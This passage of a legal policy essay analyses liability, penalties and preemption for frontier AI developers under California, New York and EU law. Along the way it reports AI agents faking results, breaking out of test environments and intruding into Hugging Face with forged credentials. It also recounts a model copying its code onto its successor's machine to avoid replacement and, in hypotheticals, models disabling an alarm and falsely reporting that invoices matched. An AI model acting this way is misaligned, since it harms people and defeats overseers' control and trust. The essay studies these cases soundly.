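Without a broader duty, outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. After OpenAI disclosed breakouts, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own, some of which happened in tests a contractor ran. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Nobody outside the companies can say how many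 more there have been. KQED notes that California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of a model's attack may have to tell the public about it even when the model's developer does not have to.

Voluntary disclosure can also affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI gave them a lot of material. But an investigator with legal powers would not need to keep the company willing to cooperate next time. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

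SB 53's one exception to the injury requirement has the same weakness as the word "evade" in its definition of catastrophic risk. A company could avoid reporting by denying that its model was deceptive and describing it as a program that tried every available means of completing a task. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act mostly avoided this problem because their test was whether the model had done something that no user requested, which investigators can usually determine by comparing the instructions with the logs.

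## Penalties, lawsuits and the defense that the AI acted on its own

A large developer that hides a critical safety incident from California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53. For the richest developers, the damages they might owe to injured people are a much bigger threat. Those damages depend mostly on ordinary liability law, and partly on whether a court allows the defense that the AI acted on its own.

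### What Pell would pay

Suppose Pell, the careless developer in the battery example, has annual revenue of $20 billion and used $500 million worth of computing to train its model. Pell ran 20 of the 400 tests it had promised, ignored an engineer's warning and released the model anyway. The resulting fire did $1.2 billion of damage to a chip factory.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later one | What triggers it |
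|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million (10% of computing cost) | $150 million (30%) | A violation that causes injury, death, property damage or theft, or imminently threatens public safety |
| Original RAISE Act | $10 million | $30 million | A breach of any duty on safety, release, reporting or honesty, even if nobody is hurt |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | A missing or inadequate document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework |
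| Amended RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | The same four failures as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | $600 million (3% of worldwide turnover) | $600 million | An intentional or negligent breach of the provider's duties, including refusing the Commission information or access |

The maximum European fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million matters only for smaller companies. The European Commission sets the fine itself, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Under the American laws, an attorney general has to sue for a penalty, and SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

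SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't penalize a developer for the fire itself. Harlow kept its promises, so it would owe the state nothing if it also reported its fire on time. Pell would owe a penalty for breaking its framework even if there had been no fire.

Pell takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) calls New York's reduced penalties "modest" and reports that Governor Hochul pressed for the cut. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing ownership filing, which would cost Pell $365,000 over a year.

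Suppose skipping the tests let Pell launch a month early and earn an extra $100 million. Neither a $1 million fine nor SB 1047's $50 million penalty would deter Pell, even if it were certain of getting caught. The European fine might, if Pell thought it had more than a one in six chance of paying the maximum.

The American totals could rise if a court counted each of the 380 tests Pell skipped as a separate violation. SB 53's maximum would then be $380 million, at $1 million per violation, and New York's would be over $1.1 billion. Neither law specifies how to count violations, and a court might well treat the skipped tests as a single broken promise. The state would have a better case for separate penalties if Pell had also published a misleading report and failed to report the fire.

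Developers can also face penalties under other statutes. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so a company that repeats a false safety claim often enough could owe more than it would for breaching SB 53.

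### Whether SB 1047 required harm first

Summaries of SB 1047 differ on whether the state could have acted before anyone was hurt. Brookings reported that, after the August 2024 amendments, the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. thezvi read the final bill as allowing injunctions before a disaster and fines after it.

The final text in AGORA supports thezvi on injunctions. The harm condition applied to the developer's civil penalty but not to injunctions, damages or attorney's fees, though anyone seeking damages would have needed a loss to claim for. The harm also did not have to be a "critical harm", as both summaries suggest, so a violation that burned down one garage could have triggered the penalty.

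Until August, the bill did the opposite. Under the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, the state could seek the penalty for any violation from 2026 on, but a court could order a company to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or posed an imminent threat. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described similar rules in June.

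The August amendments moved the harm condition from injunctions to penalties. Calvin said that stakeholders had worried about "premature enforcement", and that the new rule on injunctions was closer to existing California law, under which a wrongful act must threaten irreparable injury. The final bill no longer named shutdown and deletion as possible orders, but let a court grant any other relief it found appropriate.

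If the Attorney General had discovered Pell's skipped tests the day after release, the July version would have allowed an immediate $50 million claim, but a court could have stopped sales only if the model was already an imminent threat. Under the August version, the state could have asked a court to stop sales right away, but Pell might have paid no penalty until a fire occurred.

An order to stop the sales seems more useful, since it might have saved the factory and $50 million is less than a day of Pell's revenue. But under the August version Pell could have skipped the tests, waited to see whether anyone noticed, and run them late with little penalty. Brookings attributes the change to a request from Anthropic and thinks it made the bill significantly less protective. That is a fair criticism of the bill's power to deter, but it overlooks the power to seek an injunction.

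### Shifting the bill to customers or subsidiaries

SB 1047 would also have stopped developers from passing on their liability by contract. Suppose Pell's terms of service required every battery operator to cover any damages Pell owed for violating the bill. SB 1047 would have voided that requirement, even in a standard contract that every customer had to accept.

This rule covered liability that someone took on in exchange for using the developer's products. It might not have covered a testing contractor, who is paid to work on the model. A developer in Meta's position could perhaps still have made Irregular promise to reimburse it for a botched test, though the developer would have remained liable to the state.

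Pell might instead have put the model in a subsidiary with no assets except a leased office. SB 1047 required courts to disregard that separation, as far as the law allowed, and hold the related companies jointly liable. This applied only if the companies had set up the structure purposely and unreasonably to limit their liability, and the structure hindered collecting penalties or damages or enforcing an injunction. American courts can already disregard a sham subsidiary, but they are reluctant to do so.

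SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain neither rule. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when it determines who is a large developer, but does not make those affiliates pay the fine.

### The factory's lawsuit

None of these fines would pay for rebuilding the chip factory. SB 1047's penalties would have gone into a state fund. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. An early draft directed these to "persons aggrieved", but the final text did not specify who would receive them.

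Both versions of the RAISE Act rule out a private right of action, so the chipmaker that owned the factory could not sue Pell simply for violating them. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. But SB 1047, AGORA's copy of SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act preserve other legal claims by providing that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

The chipmaker would probably start with a negligence claim. It would have to prove that Pell owed it a duty of care, that Pell was careless, that the carelessness caused the fire and that the fire caused a loss. A duty seems likely, since a fire at a battery plant is an obvious danger to the neighbors. The skipped tests and the ignored engineer are good evidence of carelessness. SB 53 helps the chipmaker here because it requires Pell to publish a framework that anyone can compare with what Pell did.

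Causation would be harder to prove. Suppose Pell's model raised the alarm's trigger temperature in 1 of every 500 such tasks. The 380 skipped tests would then have had about a 53 percent chance of revealing this at least once (1 − (499/500)^380). Civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that its claim is more likely true than not, so the chipmaker would barely meet the standard on this point.

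It would also have to show that Pell would have noticed the problem and fixed it. If there was an 80 percent chance of Pell doing both, the overall chance that full testing would have prevented the fire falls to 43 percent, and Pell might win. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the skipped tests would have revealed the problem only about 32 percent of the time.

The chipmaker might do better to argue that Pell should not have sold the model at all after it switched off an alarm in one of only 20 tests. The chipmaker would then only have to show that the fire would not have happened without the release. Pell might reply that the operator would have bought Harlow's model, which also started a fire.

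Pell would also have most of the evidence. The chipmaker could demand logs and test records in a lawsuit, but Pell might not have logged everything. Rerunning the model might not show much either, because a language model's outputs are usually partly random and it may not repeat what it did before the fire.

### If the model is a product

In theory, the chipmaker could avoid having to prove carelessness by suing under product liability law. It would first have to persuade the court that the model, or the battery software containing it, is a product and not a service. Courts have often been unsure how to classify software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, treating its app as a product where the claims concerned its design.

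The chipmaker would then have to show a defect. Product law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe. Misalignment looks more like a design defect, because every copy of the model has the same fault. But it also somewhat resembles a manufacturing defect, because the model did something its maker never intended. If a court treated it as a manufacturing defect, it would not matter how careful Pell and Harlow had been.

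Many states expect a plaintiff claiming a design defect to describe a safer alternative. Pell would probably answer that nobody knows how to train a model that never interferes with alarms. The chipmaker does not have to solve that problem, because it could point out that Pell could have blocked the model from changing alarms without a person's approval, which is an ordinary software precaution. California law can be easier for plaintiffs, because once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

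A failure to warn could support another claim. If Pell knew that its model had switched off an alarm and did not tell the battery operators, they had no reason to add their own safeguard.

Negligence and product liability work best for physical injury or property damage. The bookkeeper's employer, who paid false invoices after relying on the model's report, lost only money. American courts often refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses, so the employer might have to rely on a contract that the developer wrote.

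Punitive damages are harder to win. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. To make Pell liable for punitive damages, the chipmaker would generally have to connect that disregard to a senior person at the company. If the engineer had used the internal reporting channel that SB 53 requires, Pell's officers and directors should have received her warning within a quarter. Misalignment alone would not be enough, so Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for it would require a change in the law.

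### California's ban on the autonomy defense

Pell might still argue that it is not responsible because the model raised the alarm temperature on its own. California has barred this defense since January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not plead "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

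AB 316 has no threshold for computing power or revenue. In the port example, neither Company A, which trained the model, nor Company B, which fine-tuned it, could use the defense. The battery operator could not use it against the chipmaker either.

The legislature was mostly acting before the defense had worked for anyone. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis of the bill reported no examples of defendants succeeding with it. The analysis described one attempt, by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada refused the discount and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

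The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried this defense, but Air Canada was an airline using a chatbot on its website, not an AI developer. The case still shows that a company will argue that its software is a separate party, even when only a few hundred dollars are at stake.

Business groups opposed AB 316 even though they accepted its purpose. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence that bore on causation or on who else was at fault. The bill that the California Legislature first considered, in January 2025, had no clause to prevent this. A September amendment addressed the objection, and the final law leaves defendants free to present:

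- any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability
- evidence that another "person or entity" was partly at fault

Pell could therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a model to raise an alarm's trigger temperature. This argument differs in legal effect from the defense that AB 316 bars, although the two sound similar because people tend to call a model's behavior autonomous when it surprises them. If Pell could simply blame the model, its tests would not matter. To argue that the behavior was unforeseeable, Pell has to discuss what its tests found and what better ones might have found.

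Harlow would do better with the same argument because none of its 2,400 tests showed the model changing the temperature. AB 316 removes a defense without creating a new ground for suing, so it does not make Harlow pay for a failure that careful testing missed. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for liability.

The comparative fault rule could matter to people hurt in the fire. In a California negligence case with several defendants, each generally pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury assigned 30 percent of the blame to the model, a burned worker might never collect that share of those damages, since the model has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examined this problem with mock jurors. AB 316 appears to prevent it, because asking the jury to blame the model would amount to arguing that the AI acted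 on its own, which the law forbids defendants to do.

The Hugging Face intrusion happened after AB 316 took effect. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses under California law, OpenAI could not argue in its defense that its agents had acted on their own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but its own technical report would make this difficult because agents had reached the internet in May and staff had let a test continue after a security alert in June. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face had left its systems poorly protected.

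AB 316 is less relevant to a state penalty case, because it covers lawsuits in which AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The state can mostly enforce SB 53 without it, because the violations are mostly the developer's own failures. For example, if Pell promised 400 tests and ran 20, Pell is responsible for the missing tests, regardless of what the model did.

### New York's "other factor"

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no equivalent of AB 316, and one of its clauses seems to leave room for the defense that AB 316 bars. Under the Legislature's amended text, nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident.

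Pell might claim that its model was the "factor". That word must cover something that "person" and "entity" do not, and a model is not a person under the Act and not clearly an entity. "Factor" could have been meant to include causes such as a model that acts without instructions.

Stronger reasons support a different reading of the clause. It refers to "another" factor, which suggests something separate from the developer and its work, such as a power failure or a customer's broken sensor. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also treats the model's conduct as the way the developer's activities contribute to harm, so it would be strange if the developer could cite that conduct as an outside cause.

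The clause lets a developer argue that a model acted alone, but it does not require a court to accept that argument. If New York tort law would reject the argument, the clause does not make it a valid defense. The clause may still encourage developers to make the argument, which AB 316 would not allow in California.

The clause should rarely matter in cases the Attorney General brings. A developer breaks the amended Act by failing to publish or report required information, tell the truth or follow its framework, none of which depends on who caused any harm. The developer might use the clause to argue that a violation was less severe and deserved a smaller penalty.

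Berman and Oberfield report that Hochul reduced developers' liability by letting them distinguish what they controlled from what a third party controlled. They seem to mean this clause, but it was already in AGORA's copy of the original RAISE Act. The original version was slightly broader because it also covered harm from "a violation of this article".

### Liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles one of the chipmaker's problems by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state must write the rules into its own law. The manufacturer is liable for a defect no matter how careful it was, and the maker of a defective component, such as a model inside battery software, can be liable too.

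Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. This is close to AB 316, but the directive also gives the injured person a claim that does not depend on negligence.

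Claims are also easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defense. Pell would struggle to use it because its own test had already shown the model interfering with an alarm. Harlow would have a better chance, but the standard is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether most developers test for it, and in the European example an outside evaluator did discover the temperature problem.

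However, the directive would not help the chipmaker, because only individuals can claim under it. It also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A worker burned in the fire could claim for her injuries, but the chipmaker, which lost a $1.2 billion factory, would have to rely on national law, as would Hugging Face.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have filled part of this gap. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims by companies. In some cases it would have let a court presume that the defendant's carelessness had led to the AI system's output, the link the chipmaker found hard to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

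### Making the AI a legal person

AB 316 and the revised directive both keep responsibility with people and companies. The opposite approach would make the AI itself the defendant. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they cause. It also raised the possibility of limiting liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund.

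The idea has some appeal as an answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap. Even if everyone at Harlow and the battery operator acted carefully, the chipmaker might still collect from a fund held in the model's name, without proving fault. The proposal also does not require anyone to believe that robots are conscious, since a company is a legal person without having a mind.

But lawmakers could get the same result without making the model a person, by making developers strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Personhood also creates a new way to avoid paying. If the model had $5 million of insurance and Pell's liability were limited, the chipmaker would recover less than half a percent of its loss. The model would then resemble the empty subsidiary that SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard.

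The Senate Rules Committee quoted a similar warning in its floor analysis of AB 316. The legal scholar Michael Duffy argued that companies which profit from developing AI should not escape liability just because the AI is a legal person. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of giving AI systems legal personality, and the Commission never proposed it as law. By 2020, the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

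Some American states have denied AI legal personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws are weak evidence of what legislators think about misaligned AI, because they also deny personhood to many other things. Idaho's statute groups AI with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's also mentions bodies of water and the weather. In those states the chipmaker could not sue the model, and would still have to prove its case against Pell.

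## Who shaped the laws and why they target developers

Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU put the main duties on developers. This fits the reply to the critics, but the reply also depends on the assumption that lawmakers did so because they worried about misaligned AI. They might instead have had reasons that apply equally to any consumer product, or the developers might have shaped the rules themselves.

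### Misalignment in the legislative record

SB 53's findings use the general term "malfunctions", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025 as a form of "misalignment", a word that critics reject. Using a classification from the International AI Safety Report, the committee wrote that malfunctions happen when people use a model as intended and it causes harm through "a misalignment between the model's functionality and its intended purpose". The category includes false statements and bias as well as loss of control.

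The committee compared Amodei's boat-racing system to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which fetches water until the workshop floods. It concluded that as AI takes on critical roles, "such misalignment could prove catastrophic". It also described experiments in which models losing at chess hacked their opponent, and a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. It acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous rogue AI is.

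An earlier document, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047, is better evidence for the reply. It opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction" and added that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The committee presented the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' weak obligations, and evidently saw no conflict between fearing AI systems and distrusting the companies that develop them.

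Concern about misalignment also led directly to SB 53's requirement that developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The committee justified this requirement by quoting the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after his veto. The report argued that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", so oversight has to cover internal testing too. There would be much less reason to examine a company's internal activities before release if misuse by customers were the only worry.

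Committee staff write these analyses, so they show what legislators were told but not why legislators voted as they did. The laws also cover models that help people make weapons, where the danger comes from a human wrongdoer but the developer still owes the duties. A legislator could therefore support SB 53 without believing anything about misalignment. Misalignment seems to explain some of the risks developers must look for better than it explains why the duty falls on developers.

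The European record is similarly mixed. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions alignment among risks that international bodies had identified, which also include deliberate misuse. Recital 101 gives a more ordinary reason for regulating model providers. Many companies build products on a single model, and even if it behaved perfectly, they would still need its provider to explain what it can do.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, criticized the conduct of the companies rather than that of their models. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers had made voluntary safety commitments but "we saw behavior that didn't add up to those commitments".

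By September 2026, Bores was also talking about rogue models. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes a statement he wrote with Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law. They feared that researchers could not prevent "their models from going rogue", and said that the leading developers had "the moral responsibility to take extraordinary action". The three lawmakers saw this lack of control as the reason for the responsibility, though critics would expect it to make developers less responsible. They issued the statement after the Hugging Face intrusion, so it is weak evidence of their thinking when they wrote their bills.

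### Ordinary reasons for binding developers

A law can impose duties on AI developers without assuming that their models have goals, just as manufacturers owe duties for many ordinary products. In his statement supporting SB 1047, Wiener said he wanted to apply "hard lessons learned over the last decade" from letting new technology grow without understanding or reducing its risks. He did not mention misalignment. Adam Billen of Encode, which supported the RAISE Act, similarly told IAPP that the Act would avoid repeating the failure to regulate social media.

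The California Report compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and to energy companies, whose internal research had predicted serious harm. It concluded that AI developers should disclose more because they have the fullest information about what their models can do. This argument depends on the developer knowing more than others about its product, whether or not the product itself deceives anyone. It therefore also applies to misalignment, since Pell knew that its model had switched off an alarm and the battery operators did not.

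Some of the reasoning was practical. An early draft of SB 1047 excluded operators of computing clusters from its definition of developers. The committee pointed out that OpenAI might then escape the law by buying a cluster and training its next model there, so it rewrote the definition to focus on whoever was "in the position to comply with the bill's requirements".

This ordinary reasoning probably best explains why the laws target developers. It explains less well why SB 53 requires so little of them. Product-safety laws often set a standard that the product must meet, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own.

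### What the companies asked for

Bores said that the original RAISE Act held companies "to even less than what they promised". Anthropic made a similar point in favor of SB 53, writing in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It preferred this approach to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill. It also argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs.

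The companies did not act as a bloc, and OpenAI's position changed considerably.

| Date | Company or group | Position |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | Anthropic | Asked for changes to SB 1047, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and called for federal rules instead |
| June 2025 | AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle | Opposed the original RAISE Act |
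| August 2025 | OpenAI | Urged Newsom to limit state-level requirements while SB 53 was pending |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Supported SB 53 |
| September 2025 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |

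The opponents of SB 53 won substantial concessions. To meet their objections, lawmakers narrowed the reporting duty, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies would have had to publish assessments of risk from internal use, but the final law requires only confidential summaries for the state. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the tech industry.

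Anthropic, a supporter of the bill, also influenced it. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed limiting the bill to developers with over $100 million in annual revenue, and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its transparency proposal. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million.

Changes to the bill's reporting requirements had consequences within a year. The July version would have required developers to report a loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have required them to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, even without evidence that this increased the risk of catastrophe. Under that version, California would have had a much stronger case that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and the forged credentials alone might have been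 enough to require a report.

The legislature did not adopt two of the trade groups' proposals. One would have made clear that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model, which would have helped Company A in the port example. The other would have given developers at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty.

This pattern suggests that industry influence better explains why SB 53 is mild than why it targets developers. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the malicious user. If the industry had chosen whom the law would bind, it probably would have chosen someone other than developers. The AI Alliance came closest in the industry to an argument based on machine autonomy when it objected that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might be used for, but that objection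 is mainly about how customers use the products.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Some also suspect that large companies support regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thought OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training could create a "moat" around established companies. New competitors would have to pay for the staff, technology and internal reviews that OpenAI already has.

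OpenAI had made much the same argument when it wanted lighter rules. In 2025 it wrote to Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura did not think this settled the matter, because a rule can protect both the public and OpenAI's market position.

The charge is fairly weak against SB 53 itself, because its revenue test spares most new developers the heavier duties. The trade groups objected to this test. Citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, they argued that small developers can build dangerous models too, and that the law should not single out large ones. The California Report had also warned against thresholds based on company size.

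SB 1047 was more open to the charge because it had no revenue test. A startup that spent $100 million of its investors' money on training would have owed the same duties as Google. The Chamber of Progress objected for a different reason, arguing that the bill treated the largest models and their derivatives better than models that new companies trained from scratch, which would "entrench the largest incumbent players".

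A company might also support a mild law to head off a stricter one. The public letters cannot establish whether Anthropic or OpenAI had this motive, since a company that did would be unlikely to mention it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with this motive, but also with the reason Anthropic gave, that a legal duty would stop competitors from undercutting one another on safety.

### Everyday harms

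Critics can also object that a law about billion-dollar disasters does nothing about the harm AI does now. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 partly supports them. It listed deepfakes, bias, unreliable output, privacy violations and lost jobs among the risks that had already had "real-world impacts", and described widespread harm from loss of control as less established. SB 53 therefore deals mainly with the risks for which legislators had the least evidence, and does not help the bookkeeper whose model reported that 200 invoices matched.

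Supporters can reply that other laws cover these cases. AB 316 applies to any AI system, however small the harm. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue. Bias in hiring software has little to do with whether a developer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so it makes sense to address it separately.

That reply holds only if those other laws survive. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that mostly requires notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state replaced the law while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it, before any court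 had ruled.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

The federal government can override state laws through preemption, which normally requires an act of Congress. Congress has not passed one for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws by other means. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC says neither the president nor the commission has the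 authority to do this. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's amended RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January 2027.

Political pressure has helped defeat an AI bill in at least one state. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the state senate's majority leader, saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

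The leading proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a draft in June, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes, and introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. The act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315. Depending on how courts read "new", existing laws might survive while states lost the power to strengthen them.

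The bill would keep generally applicable law, so the chipmaker could presumably still sue Pell for negligence. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI. The bill's federal duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it would move regulation of developers from the states to the federal government without shifting the duties to users.

In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She has not released the full text. It is unclear who would decide which law is more protective if one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other covers more incidents. The next Congress will take up the question under Democratic control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least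 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

Supporters of preemption argue that it would save money and make the rules consistent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a December panel that preemption was not a goal in itself and that companies needed "a harmonized national approach". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he was especially worried about small businesses that cannot afford to follow many different rules.

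Fiefia, who was on the same panel, agreed that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Neither side argued that developers should bear less responsibility because their models act on their own.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Three American proposals would have given AI developers one.

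The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, concerns professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use AI in their work. If a doctor relied on a faulty AI recommendation and injured a patient, the developer would generally be immune from civil liability, provided it had published specified technical documents about the model and had not acted recklessly. Lummis argued that licensed professionals are responsible for their own advice, and that clear rules would encourage innovation. The bill comes close to writing Elish's moral crumple zone into law, because the doctor would be held responsible for a fault that only the developer could have fixed. However, Lummis bases her argument on the doctor's expertise, not on any claim that the machine acts independently.

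Early versions of California's SB 813 would have let developers whose models were certified by an approved private body use that certification as a defense against claims for injury or property damage. Supporters presented this as a reward for accepting outside checks. The certifier's standards would have been very important, since an injured person might have lost her case because the model was certified.

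Illinois's SB 3444 comes closest to the kind of law that would be the strongest evidence against the reply. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, including some caused by a model acting on its own, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available, and help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it. Here too, the public argument for protecting developers was about innovation and uniformity, even though the bill would also have excused them for some autonomous behavior by their models.

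The shield could also have left developers owing less for greater damage, because it applied only to the largest disasters. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, released a model that started a fire at a battery plant. The developer might have owed the owner nothing if the fire destroyed a $1.2 billion factory, but could have had to pay in full if it destroyed only a $50,000 garage.
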